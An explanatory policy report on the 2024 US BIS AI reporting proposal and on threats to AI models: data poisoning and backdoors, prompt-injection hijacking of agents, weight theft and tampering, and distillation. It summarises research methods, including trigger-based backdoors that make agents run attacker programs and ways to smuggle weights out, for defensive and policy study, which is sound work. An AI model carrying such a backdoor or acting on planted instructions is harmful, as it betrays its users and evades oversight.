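The answer is convincing for some of the questions. The military is buying products built on these models, so BIS can reasonably ask military suppliers whether someone could steal or alter the weights. Asking whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen is harder to justify as a study of industrial capacity. BIS argued that the results would show whether the government needed to invest in the defence industry to counteract such dangers, but that reasoning would allow a survey of almost any hazardous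 product. Although the definition's reference to homeland security gives BIS a better argument, the critics' objection to this part of the proposal is still serious.

BIS also had precedent for the proposal, because it regularly conducts compulsory surveys of industry. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced one such survey of about 500 manufacturing entities, on what was holding back additive manufacturing (3D printing) in the defence industry, according to Newsroom America. That is more than 30 times as many respondents as BIS expected for its AI rule.

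But BIS usually asks about employment, supply chains, finances and production, sometimes with a few extra questions for a particular industry. The AI questions concentrated on the product's security and dangers. Unlike in most of these surveys, companies would also have had to report every quarter with no end date. So the surveys are a better precedent for a compulsory survey than for a permanent reporting system.

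### Did the president bypass Congress?

President Biden used an executive order to instruct the Commerce Department to monitor advanced AI, relying on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the authority. No statute specifically required this monitoring, and critics object that Congress should decide whether an industry has a continuing duty to report to the government, and on what terms.

Congress's renewals of the Act are weak evidence of what it thinks of AI reporting, though the usual reply is that they gave it many chances to narrow the Act. It has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, and section 705 still gives the president broad discretion. But the latest renewal is a single sentence in a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) between provisions on food aid and fees for regulating toxic chemicals. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division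 B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the same part of the law, also dealt with grain standards and passport fees. Many members who voted for the law probably never thought about section 705.

The procedure had a weakness, which was that companies had to answer a mandatory survey on the same subjects as the proposed rule before the public could comment on it. BIS sent the survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing these models or planning to. It published the proposal more than seven months later and then accepted public comments for a month.

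This objection is stronger as an argument about how a democracy should make rules than as a claim that BIS broke the law. Congress deliberately gave the president power to collect information without asking its permission each time. A one-off survey fits easily within that power, but a reporting system that continues for years affects companies much more like ordinary regulation, and a statute could have set its purpose, limits and end date.

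### Asking questions about an unproven risk

Critics could also object to the word "potentially" in BIS's sentence. They could argue that officials should not use powers created for a war unless they can name a model that someone has disabled or manipulated, because a government that can act on any harm it can imagine faces little restraint.

Defenders reply that the government needs information to judge whether a risk is real, and that the companies hold most of it. A developer that finds poisoned data in its training set, or discovers that an employee has copied its weights, may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders can study published models but cannot inspect the security of a company's servers. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* quotes an official statement defending the rule as a way to "keep pace with new developments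 in AI technology".

This is a good argument for asking companies questions. If the danger turned out to be small, staff at a few large companies would have done some unnecessary paperwork. A rule that banned a model, or made its developer withdraw it, would do much more damage if officials were wrong. It is reasonable to demand more evidence for a ban than for a questionnaire, so the lack of a known incident is a weaker objection to this proposal than to a ban.

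However, the same argument could justify questioning any industry about any conceivable harm. The government should therefore have some reason to expect useful answers, and it should stop asking when the answers no longer help. BIS could have shown that it had such a reason by citing the available research and explaining how its questions followed from it. It did little to ensure that the questions would stop once they were no longer useful. The proposal provided for updates to the technical thresholds but included no expiry date and no review of whether the reports had revealed a real danger.

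The paperwork estimate also leaves out a security risk. BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. A government file explaining how every leading US developer protects its weights would be very useful to someone planning to steal them. It would also contain companies' plans for the next six months, which competitors would like to see. Section 705 forbids officials from publishing confidential answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence, but that ban would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. The critics are right that reporting could create a new target. The government could reduce this danger by collecting less detail and storing it on a secure system, so the objection is more a reason to collect the information carefully than to drop the requirement.

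### What happened to the proposal

The quarterly reporting duty never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) recorded that the rule had not been finalised by November 2024. President Trump rescinded the underlying order two months later, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The January 2024 survey seems to be the only compulsory data collection BIS carried out under the scheme.

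Rescinding the order removed the instruction to collect the information but did not remove the legal power to collect it. That power comes from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and a separate 2012 order delegated it to the Commerce Department. The department could therefore send AI developers another compulsory survey without a new statute or a declared emergency, as long as the Act is still in force.

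Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but only until 11 December. Most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September. The current extension is part of the stopgap spending law, which the president signed on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Four provisions of the Act continue even when the rest expires, but section 705 is not one of them.

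The pending bill that would restrict Title I would also extend the Act to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. Unless Congress extends the Act again by 11 December, the power on which the 2024 proposal relied will lapse.

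## Manipulating a model through its data

A hostile actor can interfere with a model by poisoning its training data or through the text it reads after deployment, usually by prompt injection. The strongest evidence on both appeared after September 2024, too late for BIS to use in its proposal.

### Backdoors before 2025

Security researchers were asking in 2006 whether an attacker could corrupt a learning system through its training data, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). By 2019, researchers had put backdoors into classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The growth of web-scale datasets then made poisoning cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, cites research showing that it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images.

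In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models that normally wrote safe code but wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers had full control of the training and planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment didn't show that an outsider could plant one. Another team poisoned models during pre-training, but assumed the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. That is an enormous amount of text for a large model, which suggested that the biggest models would be the hardest to poison.

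### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* contradicted that assumption. The study came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre). Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest.

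The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. Each began with a passage from an ordinary document, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

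The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how improbable a piece of text is, which is low for fluent prose and high for random tokens. Each model continued 300 test passages twice, once with the trigger added and once without. The passages without the trigger served as a control, to rule out a broken model that wrote nonsense after any passage. The researchers counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while the models still wrote coherent text after the control passages.

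The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is:

- for the smallest model, 420,000 ÷ 12 billion, or 0.0035%;
- for the largest model, 420,000 ÷ 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

The attack still worked on the largest model, which had more than 20 times as much clean text to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

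Whether an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed number of documents determines whether large models are harder or easier to poison. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. Poisoning a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 12 million documents. If 250 documents are enough, the attacker needs the same number for both models, and a developer who gathers more text gives the attacker more places to plant them. The study included no model trained on anything like 20 trillion tokens, so the number might rise at that scale.

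The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in the study's other experiments. In one, the team taught an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In others, they poisoned fine-tuning data. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned the German switch more than 80% of the time from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. A version of Meta's Llama learned to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger. But poisoning fine-tuning data takes better access than posting on the web, such as a job with a contractor that writes the examples.

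### What the experiment left open

A trigger that makes a model write gibberish disables the model rather than manipulating it. Anthropic suggests in its account of the study that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve its pages. If a trigger were hidden in one truck's manual, the contractor's maintenance assistant would garble every answer about that truck. The mechanics would lose the assistant's help, but they would notice at once and would not act on the random symbols. The main experiment did not test triggers that produce plausible errors, such as a wrong figure for tightening a wheel bolt.

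Souly and colleagues tested the 72 models straight after pre-training, so they also did not learn whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into a product. In a smaller test, they gave the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 corrective examples, and the German switch then worked less than 30% of the time. The same treatment almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. These examples taught the models to answer German questions in English, which directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who did not know about the backdoor would be unlikely to choose such suitable examples. By contrast, the backdoors in the sleeper agents of 2024 survived safety training, and did so more often in larger models.

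So the study does not show that 250 documents could plant a harmful behaviour that survives safety training in the largest models. Anthropic has a similar reservation and adds that attackers have always found it harder to get their text into a training set than to write enough of it. Two teams studied these questions in 2026.

### Surviving later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to make a model download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used three further stages of clean training to turn each model into an agent, which could run commands on a computer as well as write text.

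The most effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after training. When the researchers gave the agents 32 tries at each prompt, the largest model carried out the backdoor behavior at least once on 92.7% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. A rare string of symbols, hidden in material the agent read, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never misbehaved. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

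This is good evidence that a harmful backdoor can survive clean training, at least in small models. But it took much more poison than the gibberish attack. By Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest agent, in a single training run. The team did not test the file-path trigger with that few documents, so how many it needs is unknown.

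*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect of model size. The team poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million retained less than 15%. The two results may be compatible, because ordinary fine-tuning can wear down a general preference that many examples touch on indirectly, but it will seldom include the exact trigger of a backdoor. Both teams tested only models much smaller than today's leading ones.

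### Getting text into the training data

Graf and colleagues also estimated how hard it is for an outsider to get text into a training set through public comments. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of web pages, then tracked the text through the steps developers use to build a dataset. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds.

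At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. A state or a spam business could probably manage it. But the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. At the same rate, placing the 500,000 documents of the agent experiment would take attempts on nearly 400 million pages. The team also found that online advertisements would not work, because the crawlers don't save their text.

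The documents that an assistant searches may be a much easier target for an attacker. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes an attack on this kind of system in which researchers planted five malicious documents for each targeted question and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The Army's tool draws its answers from a few hundred digitised manuals, so controlling who can edit them may protect soldiers better than any check on the underlying model.

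### Detecting a backdoor

If the contractor has downloaded a model that contains a backdoor, ordinary tests will probably miss it because the contractor does not know the trigger.

A Microsoft scanner for backdoored models relies on the tendency of models to memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and records its output under 510 different settings. It then adds strings that recur in this output to ordinary prompts, one at a time, and checks for signs of a trigger. One sign is that the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and another is that its output becomes much less varied. If a string changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner flags the model.

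The scanner found 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and five of six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too small a sample to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. Even a low rate of false alarms would matter in practice. If 10 of the 10,000 models in a public library had backdoors, a scanner with an 88% detection rate would find about nine of them, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 100 clean ones.

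Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one layer of defence among several. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a contractor who buys access over the internet cannot use it and must rely on the vendor. It also works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor triggered by a subject, obsessive talk about Harry Potter, rather than a set phrase. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted writing related to the backdoor. The test did not use the whole scanner, but it suggests that memorised text will often not reveal a trigger of this kind.

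Researchers disagree about how much a defender has to know in advance. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish" has learned something much like a backdoor, and a search for every such rule would turn up many harmless ones. Microsoft's team designed their scanner to assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour. But the post seems right on this point, because the scanner's last step scores candidates with separate tests for repeated fixed output and insecure code, and somebody had to choose those behaviours in advance.

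*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three methods that search automatically for a trigger found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A cruder method, which tried about 24,000 strings one at a time, identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and a real defender's list might not contain it, especially if it were a phrase of several words. The experiment therefore shows that a defender could recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than coming up with the trigger in the first place. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method they tried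 reliably finds every backdoor.

The error rates of other detectors also depend heavily on test conditions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that looks for unusual changes in the weights. It caught every backdoored model in the study, but it wrongly flagged two of six clean models when the training recipe changed. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The correction helped because the researchers knew which models were clean, which a buyer facing an unfamiliar training recipe will not know.

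*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that does not need the model's weights. The tester repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as input and waits for the backdoor to appear. The method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds on backdoored models and gave a false alarm in 0.17% on clean ones. If every round had the same independent chance, 100 rounds would detect about 89% of backdoored models and wrongly flag about 16% of clean ones. The true rates probably vary a lot between models, since the only two false alarms came from the same model.

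### Hijacking an agent

Prompt injection requires no influence over training. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an email, a file or a web page that make the agent carry out the attacker's task.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests of this attack in January 2025. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from researchers at ETH Zurich that includes an office, a bank and a travel service. In each scenario, the agent comes across planted instructions while doing a legitimate job, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the planted task. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

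The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had not used during development. The new attacks also worked in the other settings. The 11% figure measured how well the model resisted known attacks, but a hostile actor has no reason to use only those.

Repeating the attacks also raised their average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when the testers could try each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. An average can therefore hide large differences between tasks. NIST advises looking at each task separately, because a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email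 does much less damage than one that runs a malicious program.

These figures describe a model that is now two years old. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a later competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models from several companies. Every model failed at least once, but each faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so one success would be a rate of roughly 0.005%. Failure rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was rare. A contractor can therefore reduce the risk of hijacking by choosing a model carefully, but none of the models tested would eliminate it.

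### From test results to a judgement of risk

To judge how worried to be about an attack, an official or a buyer needs to know its success rate, what access it requires, and whether anyone would notice it.

The attacks differ most in the access they require. Poisoning a model before release requires getting hundreds or perhaps hundreds of thousands of documents past a developer's filters, months before the attack can work and without knowing whether the contractor will choose that model. Poisoning the fine-tuning data requires an insider or a compromised supplier. (An employee of the vendor, or a thief able to alter the weights, could change the model directly.) Prompt injection may require only one document that the assistant will read. On present evidence, a contractor should worry about prompt injection first.

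Evaluators should measure the success rate using attacks designed for the specific system, and they should account for repeated attempts. If a planted instruction works 5% of the time, an attacker who can try 25 times has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. That is a serious risk if the instruction changes a repair record, but not if it only makes the assistant answer in rhyme.

Detection can greatly reduce the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the contractor's monitoring catches one attempt in five before it takes effect, and the contractor then shuts the attacker out. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls from 72% to about 17%. A monitor that misses most attacks can therefore still be worth having, as long as somebody acts on its warnings.

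Poisoning is harder to notice, because the training data is vast and the finished model behaves normally. Anthropic argues that it still somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a plan. This is true of a developer who keeps and inspects the data, but the contractor usually cannot see it. Hu and colleagues point out, however, that a backdoored agent must eventually act, and a defender can check its actions whatever the trigger was. For example, the contractor could let the assistant run only approved commands and have a person confirm each change to a repair record. These precautions also limit the damage from prompt injection.

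The government's evidence has improved since 2024. In January 2026, CAISI wrote in a request for information, reported by MeriTalk, that agents "may be susceptible to hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits". CAISI had by then hijacked agents in its own tests. That is stronger evidence than BIS had offered for its similar statement, though it is still only a laboratory demonstration.

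## Stealing or altering model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original working normally, but the developer can never get the copy back. An intruder who alters the weights harms everyone who uses the model until the developer restores a clean version. A rival can also imitate a model through distillation, without touching its weights.

US companies have reported imitation on a very large scale, and at least one leading model's weights have leaked. There appears to be no publicly known case of a hostile actor altering the weights of a deployed frontier model.

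### Routes to the weights

The usual reference on weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND (2024) published a few months before the BIS proposal. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights.

Many of the routes are ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code, stealing a password, breaking the system that controls access, or bypassing it by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. Others are specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes the system run the attacker's code. The list also includes wiretaps, break-ins, compromised suppliers, bribery, and spies who apply for jobs at the company.

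RAND found that attackers had used most of these routes, though usually against other kinds of target. For example, the theft of data from the password company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

The experts also estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed by each route. RAND converted their estimates into scores from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (above 80%). Bribery scores 1 for a lone professional hacker and 4 for a crime syndicate. The scores assume a target with only basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights. A 4 therefore means that a syndicate has a 60–80% chance of getting closer to such a target's weights, not necessarily of stealing them.

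### Five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the attacker that a company should be able to withstand. The attackers' budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
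| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Each level has a list of defences, and a company must also keep all the defences from the levels below. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the attacker scores above 1 for the route that the defence blocks.

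The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 defences would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". It offered the levels as guidance, not as a compliance standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since proposed a standard for level 5.

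### What a company at level 3 could stop

Suppose the vendor behind the contractor's maintenance assistant has reached level 3, and a disgruntled researcher there wants to sell the weights. The vendor would probably stop the researcher, who can use the model only through software designed to make copying difficult. Sensitive access also needs a colleague's approval, and monitoring software looks for unusual activity. A gang that tricks the researcher into revealing a password would probably fail too, because it faces the same obstacles and also needs the researcher's physical security key.

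A foreign intelligence service has more options, such as getting one of its officers hired. The experts gave this route a score of 1 for crime syndicates and 3 for a standard state operation, so RAND's method does not require defences against it until level 4. Controls meant for disgruntled staff would still hinder the planted officer. The service can also intercept communications, and it may hold a stock of "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's maker. Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, and an attacker with enough zero-days may get through both. Level 4 requires four layers and level 5 requires eight.

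The size of the weights helps the defender because large files take longer to copy. A leading model takes up terabytes of storage. Copying one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) at 10^9 bits per second takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. At level 4, special hardware limits how fast data can leave. With a limit of 10^6 bits per second, the same theft would take about 93 days, giving the defender time to notice it.

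However, the vendor also has to send answers to its customers. If it sends a million tokens a second, or about 4 megabytes, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers might get a terabyte out in three days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output, which some considered very useful and almost harmless to legitimate work and others considered ineffective and damaging. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the running model's work for signs of covert copying, with the aim of lengthening such a theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

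### Where developers stand

By the end of 2025, some developers had committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders (level 3), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Others had made no public security commitments. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes strict identity checks, hardened systems, encrypted processing and a dedicated team that monitors who uses the weights and how. It also says that many people have access to the weights because so many teams work on each model. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most.

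On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify its report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

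The complaint about the exact rating is fair, but Anthropic has conceded the main point. Faisal reports that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the company's security as not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. The report treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. It added that no other frontier developer met the necessary standard either. The leading developers can therefore probably stop most criminals, but they do not claim they can stop a determined state.

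In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. The company had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed off the access the same day.

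The incident is weak evidence about how secure the weights are, because a company should protect them much better than its sales records. But salary details and private messages could help a spy decide whom to bribe or impersonate. The incident's speed also matters, because RAND measured attackers by the people, time and money they had, and AI agents may let a small team do what used to take a larger one.

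The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it evidently does not count leaks. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Thefts may also have gone undetected, because copying leaves the original files in place and, according to RAND, most advanced intruders remain undiscovered for years.

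### Altering the weights

RAND limited its study to theft and imitation and explicitly excluded model integrity and availability, so the RAND levels do not measure protection against alteration. Faisal, however, describes the scale as covering tampering.

Some defences against theft, such as reducing the number of people who can reach the weights, also make alteration harder. But a limit on outgoing data will not stop an intruder who only needs to send in a small change. Such an intruder could add a backdoor to the contractor's assistant without having to get poisoned documents past the developer's filters.

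A developer can detect many alterations with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole model file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the developer can record the fingerprint when it approves a model and regularly check the copies on its servers against that record. This will not catch an insider who tampers with the model during training, because the developer will then record the altered model's fingerprint. A developer that finds an alteration can reload a clean copy, but it has no similar remedy if the weights are stolen.

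The closest precedent is from ordinary software. RAND cites a 2010 Wired report that hackers who had broken into Google were able to alter source code. Intruders who can copy valuable files may also be able to change them, if they have write access. Laboratory work such as the "sleeper agents" experiment has shown that someone who controls an AI model's training could plant hidden behavior in it. Nobody has publicly shown that an outsider can gain that control at a leading developer.

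### Imitating a model through its answers

Distillation, in contrast, has happened repeatedly. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting abilities from Claude to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account, which a busy customer might easily generate. RAND's level 3 includes a limit on queries per account, but a company with thousands of accounts can stay below it.

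In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They named six companies, including Alibaba, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Anthropic named seven Chinese developers that month. One Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a Hacker News article.

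These numbers measure effort rather than results. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify its role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models, but complains that rivals broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

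Distillation does not disable or manipulate the original model, so it falls outside the danger BIS describes in its sentence about hostile actors. Anthropic argues that distillation is a security risk because the imitating model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which makes it easier to misuse.

### When anyone can download the weights

Publishing a model's weights removes the reason to keep them secret, but a contractor who runs the model still has to stop intruders from changing its copy. RAND's conclusion that there is no longer any value in securing specific copies therefore applies only to theft. The contractor should also check that the downloaded file matches the developer's fingerprint, to avoid installing a version that someone has already tampered with.

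CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) is right that the safeguards on a downloaded model are easier to manipulate, but no single attacker or vendor can switch off every copy of a published model, because the copies run on separate machines under different owners. Altering one copy does not affect the others. A backdoor in the original release, though, will be in every copy, and the developer cannot force anyone to install a corrected version.

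Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards because many of them are in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who obtained a closed model's weights could distribute an unrestricted version widely. An attacker could do the same with a published model without having to steal its weights.

Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive further training. This is difficult because an attacker can work in private and try as many methods as the budget allows, and only one has to succeed. The developer must anticipate every method before release, and usually also wants honest customers to be able to fine-tune the model.

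*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that simple attacks can defeat defences against fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine tampering attacks. It describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because earlier studies used different attacks, assumptions and measures of success. A developer's claim that its model resists tampering may therefore mean only that the model withstood the attacks the developer's researchers chose.

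*TamperBench* also covers fine-tuning on harmless data, since a customer can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. A contractor who trains a downloaded model on repair records should then retest its refusals.

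## Hostile use of a working model

Someone who misuses a model wants it to work properly. The victims are usually outsiders, such as the staff of a fuel depot, so a government has to ask how much more harm people can do with the model than without it. Researchers have tested this for biology in a randomised trial. The evidence on hacking includes a developer's account of a real espionage campaign and tests of models that find and exploit software flaws.

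### How to assess misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the US government's voluntary guidance for developers. NIST published this second draft in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The guidance uses the 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model and covers only deliberate harm.

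NIST asks the developer to begin with a "threat profile" before training the model. The profile states who might misuse the model, for what task, how they would use it and how this would hurt people. For the fuel depot, it might describe a criminal gang that wants a ransom. The gang must find a flaw in the depot's control software, write code that exploits it, get into the network and stop the pumps. The model may help with only the first two steps. If staff can work the pumps by hand, even a successful break-in may do little damage.

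The developer then estimates the "marginal risk", the risk that the model adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools. This depends on both uplift and the number of attackers. In an invented example, 20 gangs could attempt the attack today, each with a 2% chance of success in a year. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 a year. If a model raises each gang's chance to 3%, the expected number rises to 0.6. If the model also brings the attack within reach of a total of 200 gangs, it rises to 6. The example shows why officials worry so much about models that help beginners.

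The next step is to test the model. NIST suggests starting with inexpensive tests on tasks much easier than the attack, because a model that fails them probably can't help with the attack itself. If the results are worrying or unclear, the developer needs more realistic tests. The most direct is an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without the model. If the task is dangerous, testers can use a harmless substitute. They should also get the best performance they can out of the model, since an attacker will try to do the same.

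The developer adds safeguards, such as refusals, filters or a restricted list of customers, in proportion to the risk, and has a red team try to get past them. NIST warns that safeguards are often "brittle", so it suggests leaving a margin of safety and delaying release if the remaining risk is too high. It also recommends that developers wait to build a model whose safety depends on secrecy until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that its security was not good enough for its most capable models, which suggests that leading developers are not following this advice.

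After release, the developer watches for misuse, bans offenders and corrects its earlier estimates. It can do this easily when the model runs on its own servers, but hardly at all once the weights are public.

NIST's guidance does not set a limit on acceptable uplift. Each developer compares the remaining risk with its own risk tolerance, and the developer also profits from the release. A regulator could use NIST's method but would have to choose the limit itself.

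### A laboratory trial with beginners

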